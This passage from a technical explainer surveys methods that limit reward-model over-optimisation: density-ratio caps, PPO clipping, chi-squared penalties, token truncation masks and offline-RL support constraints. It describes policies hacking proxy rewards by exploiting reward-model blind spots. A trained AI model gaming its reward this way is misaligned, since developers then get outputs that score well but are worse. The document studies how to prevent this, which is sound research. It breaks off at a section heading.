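For example, let V be a standard Gaussian, so the reference policy's average true reward is 0. The table gives a quantilizer's average true reward for two kinds of error.

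| Cap C | Error exceeds x with probability 1/x² | Standard Gaussian error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.72 | 1.24 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 2.80 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the benefit peaks at a cap of about 5 and then fades. At C = 100 the average proxy reward is about 20, nearly all of it error. The reason, given in the proof of Theorem 5, is that a response of ordinary quality V needs an error X of about t − V to reach a total of t, and the tail of X is so flat that this error is almost equally likely whether V is slightly good or slightly bad. Selection therefore leaves the distribution of V nearly unchanged. A response could also reach t with a very high V, or with V and X both moderately high, but these cases are much rarer than one extreme error. With the Gaussian error, each extra unit of V makes the required error many times more likely, so selection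 favours good responses.

The right cap thus depends on a tail that developers can't measure well. In the heavy-tailed column, too loose a cap only misses a possible gain, because the true reward never falls below the reference policy's. This assumes that the error is independent of the true reward, which is probably false in practice. If the worst responses tend to have the largest errors, as in Majka and El-Mhamdi's construction, a quantilizer can lower the true reward too, and only the general bound applies.

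### PPO's clipping limits a different ratio

PPO's clipping cannot replace a cap because it is relative to the policy's previous version, so drift from the original model can accumulate over many updates. Kwa and colleagues also point out that the two limits have different purposes. Limiting change from the policy that collected the data keeps the estimates of each action's value reliable enough for the next update, while limiting change from the original model is meant to contain errors in the reward itself, which remain even when every update is accurate.

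Even within one update, clipping does not strictly cap the ratio. With the usual setting of 20%, the training objective stops rewarding increases in a token's probability beyond 1.2 times its previous value, but parameter changes that improve the objective on other tokens can still push the ratio past that limit.

Clipping also applies to individual tokens, while the reward model scores whole responses. If each of 100 tokens becomes 1.2 times as likely, the response becomes about 83 million times as likely, even though no token has passed the clipping limit. Capping the ratio for the whole response at 100 would allow an average increase of only 4.7% per token. A token-level cap would therefore have to be extremely tight, or become tighter as the response grows longer, to give the guarantee above.

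Methods that sample complete responses avoid this problem. Rejection sampling, for instance, draws responses from the reference policy and accepts each with a probability proportional to its intended density ratio. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) describes how the sampler always accepts responses whose ratios exceed its threshold M, which in effect clips those ratios at M.

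Clipping takes place before the probabilities are rescaled, so the final ratio can exceed the cap. Suppose a developer uses rejection sampling with M = 100 to imitate the KL optimum at β = 0.25 in the three-token example. That optimum gives C 966,000 times its reference probability, and clipping reduces this to 100 times. Because C had 97% of the probability, the total after clipping is only about 3.4%. Rescaling to 100% raises C's final ratio to about 2,900. The result is still far better than the unclipped policy, with about 96% on B and 0.3% on C, but the sampler needs an average of 2,900 draws to accept one response.

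### Penalties that grow with the ratio itself

A chi-squared penalty averages the density ratio itself instead of its logarithm, so it is still soft but rises much faster than the KL penalty for rare responses. The chi-squared divergence is

χ² = E_π[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] − 1.

A policy with a cap of C has a χ² of at most C − 1. If the objective is the average proxy reward minus (β/2) · χ², the best policy is

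π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · max(0, (r(x, y) − λ)/β),

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. Under the KL penalty, the density ratio grows exponentially with the reward, but here it grows in a straight line. If all rewards lie between 0 and R, the ratio is at most 1 + R/β, compared with e^(R/β) for the KL optimum. For R = 1 and β = 0.01, these limits are 101 and about 10⁴³. With a bounded reward, a chi-squared penalty therefore implies a density-ratio cap of a useful size.

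The formula also gives zero probability to any response that scores below λ. This resembles a mask, except that it removes responses for low proxy reward rather than low reference probability. In the three-token example at β = 0.25, the dull answer A scores below λ and gets zero probability, while B gets 99.998% and C about 0.002%. The KL optimum gave C 97% at the same β. Here, C's share would not reach 1% until the developer lowered β to 0.0004.

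The connection to reward errors comes from the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality. Let ε² be the reward model's mean squared error on responses from the reference policy. The average absolute error under any other policy is then at most

√(1 + χ²) · ε.

A chi-squared penalty thus acts on a quantity that directly limits how wrong the policy's proxy reward can be, provided the error has a finite variance. A KL limit gives this guarantee only for light-tailed errors, while a density-ratio cap gives it for any error with a finite mean. An error that exceeds x with probability 1/x³ has a finite variance, so a chi-squared limit would control it and a KL limit would not. The 1/x² error used above has a finite mean but an infinite variance, so of the three only a cap controls it.

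### Chi-squared preference optimisation

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) builds this penalty into direct preference optimisation (DPO), an alternative to RLHF that trains the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. DPO treats β log z as the reward of a response, where z is the response's density ratio, and raises this reward for the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The paper's method, χPO, replaces log z with z + log z, which corresponds to adding a chi-squared penalty to the usual KL penalty. The KL penalty has to remain because, with a chi-squared penalty alone, the policy can give a response zero probability, and the policy then no longer determines the reward.

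Their main guarantee compares the trained policy with any other policy π*. It depends on how well the reference policy covers π*, which they measure by

K = E_π*[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)].

A policy that always gives one particular response has a K equal to one divided by that response's reference probability. With n preference pairs and |Π| candidate policies, Theorem 3.1 states that, with high probability, π* beats the trained policy by at most about

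√(K · log|Π| / n) + β · K + log|Π| / (β · n),

leaving out factors that depend on the range of rewards. The second term is the cost of caution and grows with β. The third is the cost of over-optimisation and grows as β shrinks. With the best β, the whole bound is proportional to the first term.

χPO is guaranteed to do nearly as well as any policy that the reference policy covers well, even if other candidates are poorly covered. Guarantees for DPO require good coverage of every candidate policy. The χPO theorem assumes that people's preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model, in which the probability of preferring one response depends only on the difference between the two true rewards. It also requires that both responses in each pair come from the reference policy, that the candidate policies include the ideal solution, and that the rewards they imply lie in a limited range. The omitted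 factors can be large; one is e^(2R), which is about 22,000 for R = 5. The best β depends on K and on the true reward, neither of which the developer knows.

Without the preference assumption, preferences can be arbitrary, for example circular, and good coverage of one desirable policy is no longer enough. Huang, Zhan and colleagues construct two such problems and show that every algorithm fails on at least one of them by a fixed amount, however much data it has.

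An example with four possible responses illustrates χPO's advantage over DPO. The data consist of n = 10,000 preference pairs. A plain answer has a reference probability of 1/2 and a reward of 1/2. Two rare answers each have a probability of 1/20,000, and one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth response is filler, which has a reward of 0 and takes up the remaining probability. With a probability of about 14%, neither rare answer appears in the data, and training may then swap their rewards. If it does, DPO at β = 0.04 puts about 96% of its probability on the bad answer, while χPO at the same β puts about 0.06% there and almost all the rest on the plain answer.

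In this simple example, DPO strikes a good balance at a β of about 0.11, with roughly 1% probability on the bad answer and 1% on the filler. They conclude from the example that no β gives DPO a good balance, but that result rests on a more elaborate construction in their appendix.

In the experiment, a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained to summarise posts from the TL;DR dataset. GPT-4o judged the summaries against a baseline, and the win rates are averages over three runs.

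| β | Epochs | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

χPO tolerated a weak penalty and long training much better. Its best result was no better than DPO's, however, since the difference of 0.7 points in the first row is well within the standard errors. An equal β is also not an equal restraint. χPO stayed much closer to the reference policy at the same β, so some of its robustness might be available to DPO at a higher one.

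### Chi-squared regularisation without training

Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, apply the chi-squared penalty as the model generates a response, without changing its weights. Their algorithm, InferenceTimePessimism, draws N responses from the reference policy, scores them, and uses the scores to estimate λ, the constant in the formula for the chi-squared optimum. It then uses rejection sampling to accept each response with probability proportional to max(0, (r − λ)/β), and returns the first one accepted. If it accepts none, it returns an extra draw from the reference policy.

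The chi-squared optimum has a density ratio of at most about R/β, so imitating it takes on the order of R/β samples, up to a logarithmic factor. Imitating the KL optimum in the same way would take a number of samples exponential in R/β.

The guarantee again compares the result with any policy π* of coverage K. The rewards have to lie between 0 and R, and the reward model's mean squared error under the reference policy is ε². If N is large enough, π* beats the algorithm by at most a constant times

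√(K · ε²) + β · K + ε²/β.

With the best β, this is proportional to √K · ε. Huang, Block and colleagues also prove that for any method there is a problem on which it falls short by at least a quarter of √K · ε, so no algorithm can improve on this rate in general by more than a constant factor.

For best-of-N, the corresponding bound is

R · K · log(R/ε)/N + √N · ε.

The first term falls as N grows, because more draws are more likely to include a good response. The second rises because the density ratio can be as high as N, so 1 + χ² in the Cauchy–Schwarz bound can also reach N. N therefore determines both how much computation is used and how loose the cap is. In the worst case, even the best N gives an error that shrinks only as ε^(2/3). InferenceTimePessimism sets these separately, using N for computation and β for caution, and its guarantee holds however large N becomes.

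Best-of-N does nearly as well if the maximum density ratio of π* is small, and not only the average. This probably explains the modest differences in the experiments by Huang, Block and colleagues, who tested the methods on mathematics and science questions whose answers are either right or wrong. For these questions, the ideal policy spreads its probability over the correct answers, so its maximum and average ratios are the same.

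With Phi-3-Mini as the reference policy and 8,192 samples per question, the clearest gap between best-of-N and InferenceTimePessimism was on the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K. With the weakest of four reward models, best-of-N lowered accuracy by 5.6% relative to the reference policy, while InferenceTimePessimism changed it by +0.9%, about the size of the error margin. With the strongest reward model, best-of-N did slightly better, gaining 13.1% against 12.4%. Many of the other differences were not statistically significant. The comparison also used the best β for InferenceTimePessimism but did not tune N for best-of-N. Tuning N would have helped most where the reward model was weak.

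### Correlated proxies

The guarantees so far measure a reward model by its squared error. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use its correlation with the true reward instead, which they write for general reinforcement learning and which also covers rewards that people specify by hand. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and true reward on the reference policy's behaviour, and let σ_proxy and σ_true be their standard deviations there. Theorem 5.1 states that for any policy within the reference policy's support,

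(true gain)/σ_true ≥ (1/ρ) · [(proxy gain)/σ_proxy − √((1 − ρ²) · χ²)].

Both gains are relative to the reference policy. If ρ = 0.8 and χ² = 4, the subtracted term is 0.6 · 2 = 1.2. If the proxy reward has risen by 1.5 standard deviations, the true reward has risen by at least 0.375. If the proxy reward has risen by only 1.1, the bound is negative and the true reward may have fallen.

Laidlaw and colleagues therefore maximise the proxy reward minus σ_proxy · √(1 − ρ²) · √χ². The correlation ρ determines the penalty's coefficient, which falls from 0.87σ_proxy at ρ = 0.5 to 0.14σ_proxy at ρ = 0.99. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this framework, explains that a weak correlation thus keeps the policy closer to the reference. For coverage, the theorem assumes only that the policy does nothing to which the reference policy gives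 zero probability, and χ² accounts for poor coverage beyond that. The theorem doesn't guarantee an improvement, but a positive right-hand side proves that the true reward has risen. This test depends on the estimate of ρ, which a few rare blind spots can distort.

The RLHF experiment used a small reward model as the proxy and a larger one as the true reward. With the best coefficient for each penalty, the median true reward over five runs was 16.94 for chi-squared and 16.81 for KL. The reference policy scored 16.37, and training with no penalty ended at 9.16. Almost all the benefit came from having some penalty. The gap between the two penalties was smaller than the variation among the KL runs, although the chi-squared runs varied less and chi-squared worked over a wider range of coefficients.

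The bound applies to the distribution of situations and actions that the policy produces over time, which Laidlaw and colleagues call its occupancy measure. For a chatbot that answers once, this is the same as the distribution of responses. An agent that acts repeatedly is different, because small changes in each action can lead to situations the reference policy almost never reaches. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a chi-squared penalty on the action probabilities gave a true reward of −74,800, no better than the reference policy's −72,600. Applying the same penalty to the occupancy measure raised the true reward to −47,600.

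## How is a policy restricted to likely tokens during training?

Density-ratio caps and chi-squared penalties limit how far training can promote an unlikely response, while truncation removes unlikely tokens entirely. Truncation is harder during training than in a finished model because the loss has to use the same restricted set of tokens as the sampler. The policy's probabilities also change as it learns, so it matters which model sets the cutoff.

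### One masked step

The softmax computes its probabilities from a raw score for each token, called a logit. A training run with truncation takes five steps at each position:

1. Compute the allowed set from a model's next-token probabilities, using a rule such as top-k, top-p or min-p.
2. Replace the logit of every other token with minus infinity.
3. Apply the softmax. The masked tokens get a probability of zero, and the allowed tokens keep their relative proportions.
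4. Draw a token.
5. When computing the loss, mask the same tokens again before working out the probability of the token drawn.

*Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (Hewitt, Manning and Liang, 2022) defines the truncated distribution as P(token)/Z for tokens in the allowed set and zero for all others, where P is the model's probability and Z is the sum of P over the allowed set.

In the three-token example, the logits can be the logarithms of the probabilities, which are −0.36 for A, −1.20 for B and −13.82 for C. Min-p with a fraction of 0.1 keeps every token whose logit is at least the highest logit plus log 0.1. That threshold is −2.66 here, so C drops out. *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) uses this test to build the mask without computing a full softmax, since the threshold depends only on the highest logit. The paper's code sets masked logits to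 −50 instead of minus infinity, because multiplying a zero probability by an infinite logarithm would give an undefined gradient. A masked token then has a probability of about 10⁻²², which is effectively zero.

### The same mask in the loss

Policy-gradient algorithms such as PPO and GRPO adjust the logits after each token is sampled. If the sampled token earns a reward of R, its logit changes in proportion to R · (1 − π), where π is its probability. The logit of every other token changes in proportion to −R · π′, where π′ is that token's probability. A masked token has zero probability and is never sampled, so its logit gets no gradient.

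*A Closer Look at Invalid Action Masking in Policy Gradient Algorithms* (Huang and Ontañón, 2020) gives an example with four actions that have equal logits and each earn a reward of 1. The third action is invalid, so the sampler chooses among the other three with probability 1/3 each. The first two rows below are the paper's gradients when the sampler draws the first action. The last two rows average over the three possible draws.

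| Gradient on the logits | Action 1 | Action 2 | Action 3 (masked) | Action 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 drawn, mask in sampler and loss | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0 | −0.33 |
| Action 1 drawn, mask in sampler only | 0.75 | −0.25 | −0.25 | −0.25 |
| Average, mask in sampler and loss | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average, mask in sampler only | 0.08 | 0.08 | −0.25 | 0.08 |

The valid actions all earn the same reward, so there is nothing to learn and the average gradient should be zero. If the mask is applied only in the sampler, each update lowers the invalid action's probability. With a reward of −1, each update would raise that probability instead. GRPO subtracts the average reward of a group of responses, which roughly cancels this error on average.

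PPO and GRPO clip the ratio of a token's current probability to its probability when the sampler drew it, and subtracting an average does not correct this ratio. In the example, a valid action has a probability of 1/3 in the sampler but 1/4 in an unmasked loss, so the ratio is 0.75 before the policy has learned anything. With the usual clipping range of 0.8 to 1.2, a token with a ratio below 0.8 and a below-average reward gets no gradient. The algorithm would therefore learn only from draws with above-average rewards. Real masks usually remove less probability at each position, but the error compounds across tokens. If they remove 3% per token, a 100-token response is about 21 times less likely in the loss than in the sampler.

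With the mask in both places, the update is exact for the masked policy. Huang and Ontañón prove this by noting that masking either leaves a logit unchanged or replaces it with a constant, and both operations are differentiable. Deciding which tokens to allow is not differentiable, so Li and colleagues treat the allowed set as fixed within each update.

Huang and Ontañón also compared a hard mask with a soft penalty in μRTS, a small strategy game in which an agent earned points for harvesting resources and carrying them to its base. The mask removed invalid units and attack targets from the agent's choices, while the penalty subtracted points for invalid orders. The table shows average scores over four runs, using the best of four penalty sizes on each map.

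| Map size | Mask in sampler and loss | Mask in sampler only | Penalty, no mask | Trained with mask, run without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 40.0 | 59.6 | 40.0 | 33.5 |
| 10 × 10 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 0.5 | 25.9 |
| 16 × 16 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 1.0 | 17.3 |
| 24 × 24 | 40.0 | 38.5 | 0.5 | 17.4 |

Masking only the sampler did not lower the scores much, and on the smallest map it gave the highest score. But the policy changed far more between updates, and on the largest map it took 49% of the training time to reach a score of 40, compared with 18% with the mask in both places. *Gym-μRTS* (2021) reports that masking in both places was clearly better in the full game, which is much harder than harvesting.

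The failure of the penalty for invalid moves on larger maps is weak evidence about the KL penalty. On the 24 × 24 map, a random choice of unit was valid about once in 300 tries, so an agent without a mask almost never found a reward to learn from. A language model, by contrast, starts from a reference policy that already puts most of its probability on sensible tokens. A game's rules also determine exactly which moves are invalid, whereas an unlikely token may be the right one.

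The last column matters more for language models, because it shows that a policy trained with a mask can depend on the mask. Ramamurthy, Sifa, Bauckhage and colleagues (2022), in *Is Reinforcement Learning (Not) for Natural Language Processing*, likewise found that sampling had to work the same way in training and in use, especially for translation. When it didn't, they saw high rewards in training but low scores in testing.

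In the three-token example, if training adjusts the logits directly and reaches the masked optimum at β = 0.25, removing the mask afterwards gives C a probability of about 0.0000004, which is even lower than at the start. But a real network shares its parameters across tokens and contexts, so a logit can change even when it gets no gradient of its own. *Overcoming Valid Action Suppression in Unmasked Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2026) reports that, because of such sharing, training without a mask can suppress valid actions in unvisited situations when it pushes down the same actions in visited situations where they are invalid. Masking the loss removes that pressure, but the masked tokens' logits can still change through the shared parameters.

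### Why unlikely tokens are suspect

The case for discarding unlikely tokens comes from the way language models learn. During pretraining, the loss on each observed word is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave it, so a probability of zero would make the loss infinite. Models therefore hedge by giving every word some probability. Hewitt and colleagues idealise this as a mixture:

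P = λ · P_true + (1 − λ) · Q.

The model's distribution is assumed to be λP_true + (1 − λ)Q, where P_true is the distribution of real text, Q is a smoothing distribution that is close to uniform over the vocabulary, and λ is near 1. A word that could never occur in real text gets its probability only from Q. If λ is at least 0.8, the vocabulary has 50,000 words and no word's probability under Q is more than 1.5 times the uniform value, such a word has a probability of at most 0.000006. Any word with a higher probability can therefore occur in real text, while a word with a lower probability may or may not.

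Smoothing matters more in long texts. If 1% of the probability at each position comes from Q, a 100-token response has a 63% chance of containing at least one token from Q. One bad token can spoil what follows. Hewitt and colleagues show this with a model that predicts each word from the previous four. Once the model draws a word that never followed those four in its training data, the next context is also new, so the model has only the smoothing to predict from, and the text turns into nonsense.

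They derive two principles from the mixture. Truncation should keep any word with a substantial probability, and it should remove a word only if its probability is also low relative to the rest of the distribution. Top-p breaks the first principle. After "Donald", GPT-2 large gives "Trump" a probability of 0.96, so top-p with p = 0.95 removes all words except "Trump". In training, this would also stop learning at that position, because the only allowed token has a masked probability of 1 and its gradient is proportional to 1 − 1 = 0. A fixed cutoff breaks the second principle. If 10,000 words are equally plausible, each has a probability of 0.0001, and a cutoff of 0.0009 would remove them all.

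Their own rule, η-sampling, sets the cutoff to the lower of a fixed value ε and √ε · exp(−h), where h is the distribution's entropy, a measure of how evenly probability is spread. With ε = 0.0009, the cutoff for the 10,000 equally likely words falls to 0.000003, so all of them stay. After "Donald", the cutoff remains 0.0009. Human raters found long documents generated with η-sampling more plausible than those from earlier methods.

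Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, reach a similar conclusion without assuming that the smoothing is nearly uniform. If the model always gives a token at least half its true probability, tokens that can occur in real text receive at least half of the model's total probability, so an impossible token receives at most half. In general, if the model never underestimates the logarithm of a token's true probability by more than δ, it never overestimates a token's probability by more than 1 − e^(−δ). A cutoff at or above that value removes every impossible token.

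The guarantee requires too accurate a model to justify the cutoffs that developers use. It covers a cutoff of 0.0001 only if the model never underestimates any token's probability by more than about 0.01%. If the model can underestimate a probability by a factor of two, the cutoff has to be 0.5, which leaves at most one token and often none. The theorem explains why a cutoff can work, but the much lower cutoffs used in practice depend on something like the even smoothing that Hewitt and colleagues assume.

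Finlayson and colleagues also point out that no cutoff can remove a bad token while keeping a less likely good one. One known cause of such misrankings is the softmax bottleneck. The model computes tens of thousands of logits from a much shorter vector, about a thousand numbers in their GPT-2 models, so it cannot set each probability independently. Their alternative rejects a token if the model's output is consistent with a distribution that gives that token zero probability. In a toy example with three tokens, it rejects one with a probability of 33% and keeps one with 17%. For GPT-2, it improved an automatic measure of similarity to human text when the settings were restrictive, but human raters preferred it only narrowly (48% to 47% in one comparison and 43% to 38% in another).

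Both analyses define a good token as one that could occur in real text, and neither involves a reward model. A token that never occurs in real text is probably also rare in a reward model's training data, so truncation should prevent some scoring errors. But the opener "Solution" is ordinary text, and a judge still scored it too highly. The mixture also describes a model that has only been pretrained. Once reinforcement learning has changed the probabilities, a token may be unlikely because it earned low rewards, or likely because the reward model scores it too highly. A cutoff on the trained policy's own probabilities therefore loses part of its statistical basis as training proceeds.

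### A mask from a recent copy of the policy

Ramamurthy and colleagues added truncation to PPO in 2022 and called the method Natural Language Policy Optimization (NLPO). They suspected that PPO was unstable on language because the vocabulary is so large, with about 32,000 tokens for T5 and 50,000 for GPT-2. NLPO keeps a copy of the current policy, allows only the copy's top-p tokens, and refreshes the copy after a fixed number of updates. The main setting was p = 0.9. NLPO also keeps the usual KL penalty towards the initial model.

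They tested NLPO on seven tasks: continuing film reviews positively, writing a sentence from a list of concepts, summarising news, describing tables, translating English into German, answering questions about stories, and chatting. The models were small even for the time, with 117 million parameters for the film reviews and 220 million for the other tasks. The review task shows the effect of the mask most directly. Its reward was a sentiment classifier's score. Perplexity measures how improbable the text is under GPT-2, so a higher value suggests less natural text.

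| Training on film reviews | Sentiment score | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.489 | 32.2 |
| PPO with KL penalty | 0.602 | 33.8 |
| NLPO with KL penalty | 0.611 | 33.8 |
| PPO without KL penalty | 0.838 | 41.9 |
| NLPO without KL penalty | 0.858 | 41.4 |

With the KL penalty, the mask changed the results very little. Without the penalty, NLPO and PPO gave almost identical results, with steeply higher sentiment scores and less natural text. Ramamurthy and colleagues conclude that models hack the reward if the KL penalty is removed entirely. The mask did not replace the penalty, at least at p = 0.9. With the penalty in place, stricter masks kept perplexity near 32.4 but lowered the sentiment score to 0.588 at p = 0.5 and 0.579 at p = 0.1.

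Human raters judged quality and fluency on five of the tasks, with three raters per sample. Overall, they ranked the methods from best to worst as follows: supervised training followed by NLPO, supervised training alone, supervised training followed by PPO, NLPO alone, PPO alone, and no training. The second and third were close, as were the fourth and fifth. When both algorithms started from a supervised model, raters preferred NLPO to PPO on all five tasks. This is evidence that adding the mask to the KL penalty helped, but it doesn't show why. Ramamurthy and colleagues hypothesise that a recent copy of the policy contains more information about the task than the initial model does. They acknowledge that using such a mask means balancing that benefit against the risk of reward hacking.

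### Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning

Li and colleagues mask for a different reason, a numerical mismatch between two programs used in large training runs. One program generates responses quickly, and the other computes the gradients more precisely. Both use the same parameters, but they round numbers and order their sums differently, so their probabilities differ slightly. The training program then computes gradients as if a response came from its own distribution, when it came from a slightly different one. These errors add up over long responses and can make training collapse.

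Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning applies min-p in both the generator and the trainer, with a fraction ρ of e⁻¹³, or about 0.0000023. This removes any token that is more than about 440,000 times less likely than the most likely token. Each program computes its own allowed set. If a response contains a token outside the trainer's set, the trainer gives the whole response a weight of zero. Li and colleagues call the resulting gradient estimate unbiased, but this is strictly true only if the generator's set includes every token in the trainer's set, since the generator can't sample the others.

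Their theory assumes that the two programs' logits differ by at most a small amount m. The logarithm of a token's probability can then differ by at most about

2m · (1 − p),

where p is the token's probability. For m = 0.01, the limit is 0.0002 for a token with a probability of 99%, and 0.02 for one with a probability of one in a million. The errors also have a consistent direction. The generator draws a token more often when rounding happens to raise its probability, so the tokens in the training data tend to be ones that the generator overestimates.

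These results explain why nearly certain tokens are safe, but not why removing only the extreme tail should help. A token with a probability of 10% has a limit of 0.018, almost the same as the one-in-a-million token, and the tendency to overestimate it is nearly as strong. Li and colleagues say that relative errors explode in the extreme tail, but their assumption of bounded logit differences rules this out. The benefit probably comes from rounding errors in the tail that are larger than the theory allows.

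They also bound the cost of the mask. The average reward of the masked policy differs from that of the unmasked policy by at most

R_max · T · (1 − Z_min),

where R_max is the largest reward, T is the number of tokens in the response and Z_min is the lowest total probability that the mask keeps at any step. In their experiments the largest reward was 1 and responses could have 16,384 tokens. If the mask removed 0.01% at every step, the bound would be 1.6, which is more than the whole range of rewards. It falls to 0.01 only if the mask never removes more than about 0.00006%. Li and colleagues report that the allowed set holds effectively all the probability in nearly all contexts, so the real cost may well be tiny, but the bound alone doesn't establish that.

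They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on mathematics problems with RLOO, an algorithm that compares each response with others to the same prompt. Without a correction for the mismatch, the divergence between the two programs grew rapidly and training collapsed early. Pruning kept the divergence stable. The best result on the 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, averaged over 32 attempts per problem, came from combining pruning with masked importance sampling, another correction for the mismatch. It exceeded the uncorrected run's peak score by 26.55%, but that gain reflects both corrections, not pruning alone.

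These experiments gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and used no reward model whose errors the policy could exploit. Li and colleagues tracked the divergence between two computations of the same policy, which can be zero however far that policy has moved from the reference. The experiments are evidence that removing the extreme tail stabilises training, but they provide no evidence about blind spots.

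### Saved sampling masks

Large training runs have also used truncation. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025), the technical report on the open model of that name, describes a technique called Keep Sampling Mask. The policy generates responses with top-p sampling, and the system saves the set of allowed tokens at each position. When the training program computes the loss, it applies the saved sets as masks to the updated policy. The sampler and the loss therefore always use the same allowed set, even if the updated policy would have produced a different one. In Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning, the sets can differ because each program computes its own.

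DeepSeek-AI uses truncation to keep extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets, and saves the masks to prevent the ratio problem described above, which had made training unstable. It observed that the combination preserved language consistency, meaning that the model did not drift into mixing languages. The training mix included general tasks scored by a reward model, but DeepSeek-AI does not credit the mask with reducing reward hacking. A separate KL term limits movement away from the reference policy, and DeepSeek-AI found that a weak KL penalty, or none, could work better in some domains, such as mathematics.

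The same technical report also describes Off-Policy Sequence Masking, which drops below-average responses from the loss when the policy has changed too much since generating them. Despite the name, it is not a support constraint, because it doesn't forbid any tokens.

### A mask that moves with the policy

In all three methods, the mask is computed from the policy being trained or a recent copy of it. This mask can come to include tokens that it excluded at the start, even if training never rewards them. Suppose tokens D, E and F have probabilities of 95%, 4% and 1%, and min-p keeps every token that is at least 4% as likely as the most likely one. The mask includes E, which is 4.2% as likely as D, and excludes F, which is 1.1% as likely. If E receives a higher reward than D, training raises E's logit, lowers D's by the same amount and leaves F's unchanged. When D and E become equally likely,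 each has a probability of 48.8% and F has 2.5%. F is now 5.1% as likely as D or E, so the mask includes it.

The policy will then draw F about once in 40 attempts. If F is a blind spot, its high proxy reward will make it more common, and the mask will not remove it again while it remains likely. A mask from the original probabilities would have excluded F throughout. NLPO's copy lags behind the policy by a fixed number of updates, which delays F's rise but doesn't prevent it, much as PPO's clipping slows drift without limiting the total. Saved masks don't prevent it either, because each new batch of responses has new masks.

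A developer could turn NLPO into a constraint relative to the reference policy by never refreshing the copy. No response could then contain a token below the reference policy's cutoff, regardless of its proxy reward or the length of training. This would require more computation than a KL penalty. The mask needs the reference policy's full distribution before each draw, so the two models have to run side by side during generation. For a KL penalty, the reference policy can process the finished response in a single pass, because the penalty only needs reference probabilities for tokens already drawn. Dai and colleagues leave unsupported tokens available and penalise their estimated value instead.

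A frozen mask also depends heavily on the quality of the reference policy. Ramamurthy and colleagues saw a similar problem with the KL penalty on two tasks, writing sentences from concepts and describing tables. The initial model was so poor at both that penalizing the policy for diverging from it made the policy repeat parts of its input. Using a supervised model as the reference reduced the problem. They add that a mask with no information about the task will eliminate the wrong tokens.

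## Why did offline reinforcement learning turn to support constraints?

Masks on unlikely tokens resemble an older idea from offline reinforcement learning, where an algorithm learns a policy from a fixed dataset and cannot try out actions itself. Researchers use offline learning for tasks such as driving and robotics, where letting an untrained policy experiment would be dangerous or expensive. Each record in the dataset contains a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. The behaviour policy is whatever chose those actions, such as a group of human drivers or an earlier program. Many standard algorithms can in theory learn from any policy's data, but in practice they often failed badly, for a reason that closely resembles over-optimisation of a reward model.

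### How maximisation selects errors

Most of these algorithms learn a Q-function, which estimates the total future reward from taking action a in state s and acting as well as possible afterwards. Q-learning repeatedly moves the estimate towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

where r is the reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over all actions a′. The discount factor γ is slightly below 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The target contains the function's own estimates, which researchers call bootstrapping.

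If the dataset has no record of an action in s′, no data corrects the estimate of its value. Some estimates will be too high, and the maximum selects those. Suppose ten absent actions are all worth 0, and their estimates have independent Gaussian errors with a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate then averages about 1.54. The update passes this overestimate back to the previous state, and later updates pass it back further. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (Kumar, Tucker and colleagues, 2019) derives how the errors accumulate. If each update adds an error of at most δ, the total can reach δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ for γ = 0.99.

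*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) named the problem extrapolation error and listed three causes. The most obvious is missing records. The second is that when an action's outcome is partly random, a few records may misrepresent it. The third is that training concentrates on the most common records, so the estimates may be poor for actions that the new policy prefers.

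In one of their tests on Hopper, a simulated robot, two agents ran the same algorithm on the same records. One chose the actions that produced the records, and the other only learned from them. The second did much worse in every trial. In another test, the records came from an expert, but the agent soon learned to take non-expert actions because it overestimated their value. Kumar and colleagues saw the same pattern with expert data for HalfCheetah, another simulated robot. The policy's estimated values were enormous while its actual returns were negative, and more data did not help.

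An agent that can act in its environment usually corrects such errors by trying the overrated action and receiving a lower reward than expected. An agent learning only from a fixed dataset can't try the action, so it can't correct the error this way.

### BCQ

Fujimoto and colleagues responded by restricting the maximum to actions in the dataset. They proved that, for small problems with deterministic outcomes and complete trajectories, this version of Q-learning finds the best policy that uses only recorded actions. From any recorded state, that policy does at least as well as the behaviour policy.

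A robot's actions are continuous, so the same action almost never occurs twice. Batch-Constrained deep Q-learning (BCQ) therefore trains a generative model to propose actions like those in the data. It draws n proposals, adjusts each by at most a small amount Φ, and takes the one with the highest estimated value. With n = 1 and Φ = 0, BCQ imitates the data, and with a very large n and Φ it approaches ordinary Q-learning. If Φ is 0, BCQ is best-of-N sampling with the Q-function as the proxy reward, so an action's density under BCQ is at most n times its density under the generative model.

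In one test, an expert acted randomly 30% of the time and added noise to its other actions. BCQ clearly outperformed this noisy expert, while imitation and standard reinforcement learning did poorly. But *Benchmarking Batch Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019) found that when all the data came from a single behaviour policy, the existing offline algorithms did not outperform that policy.

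### Support instead of distribution

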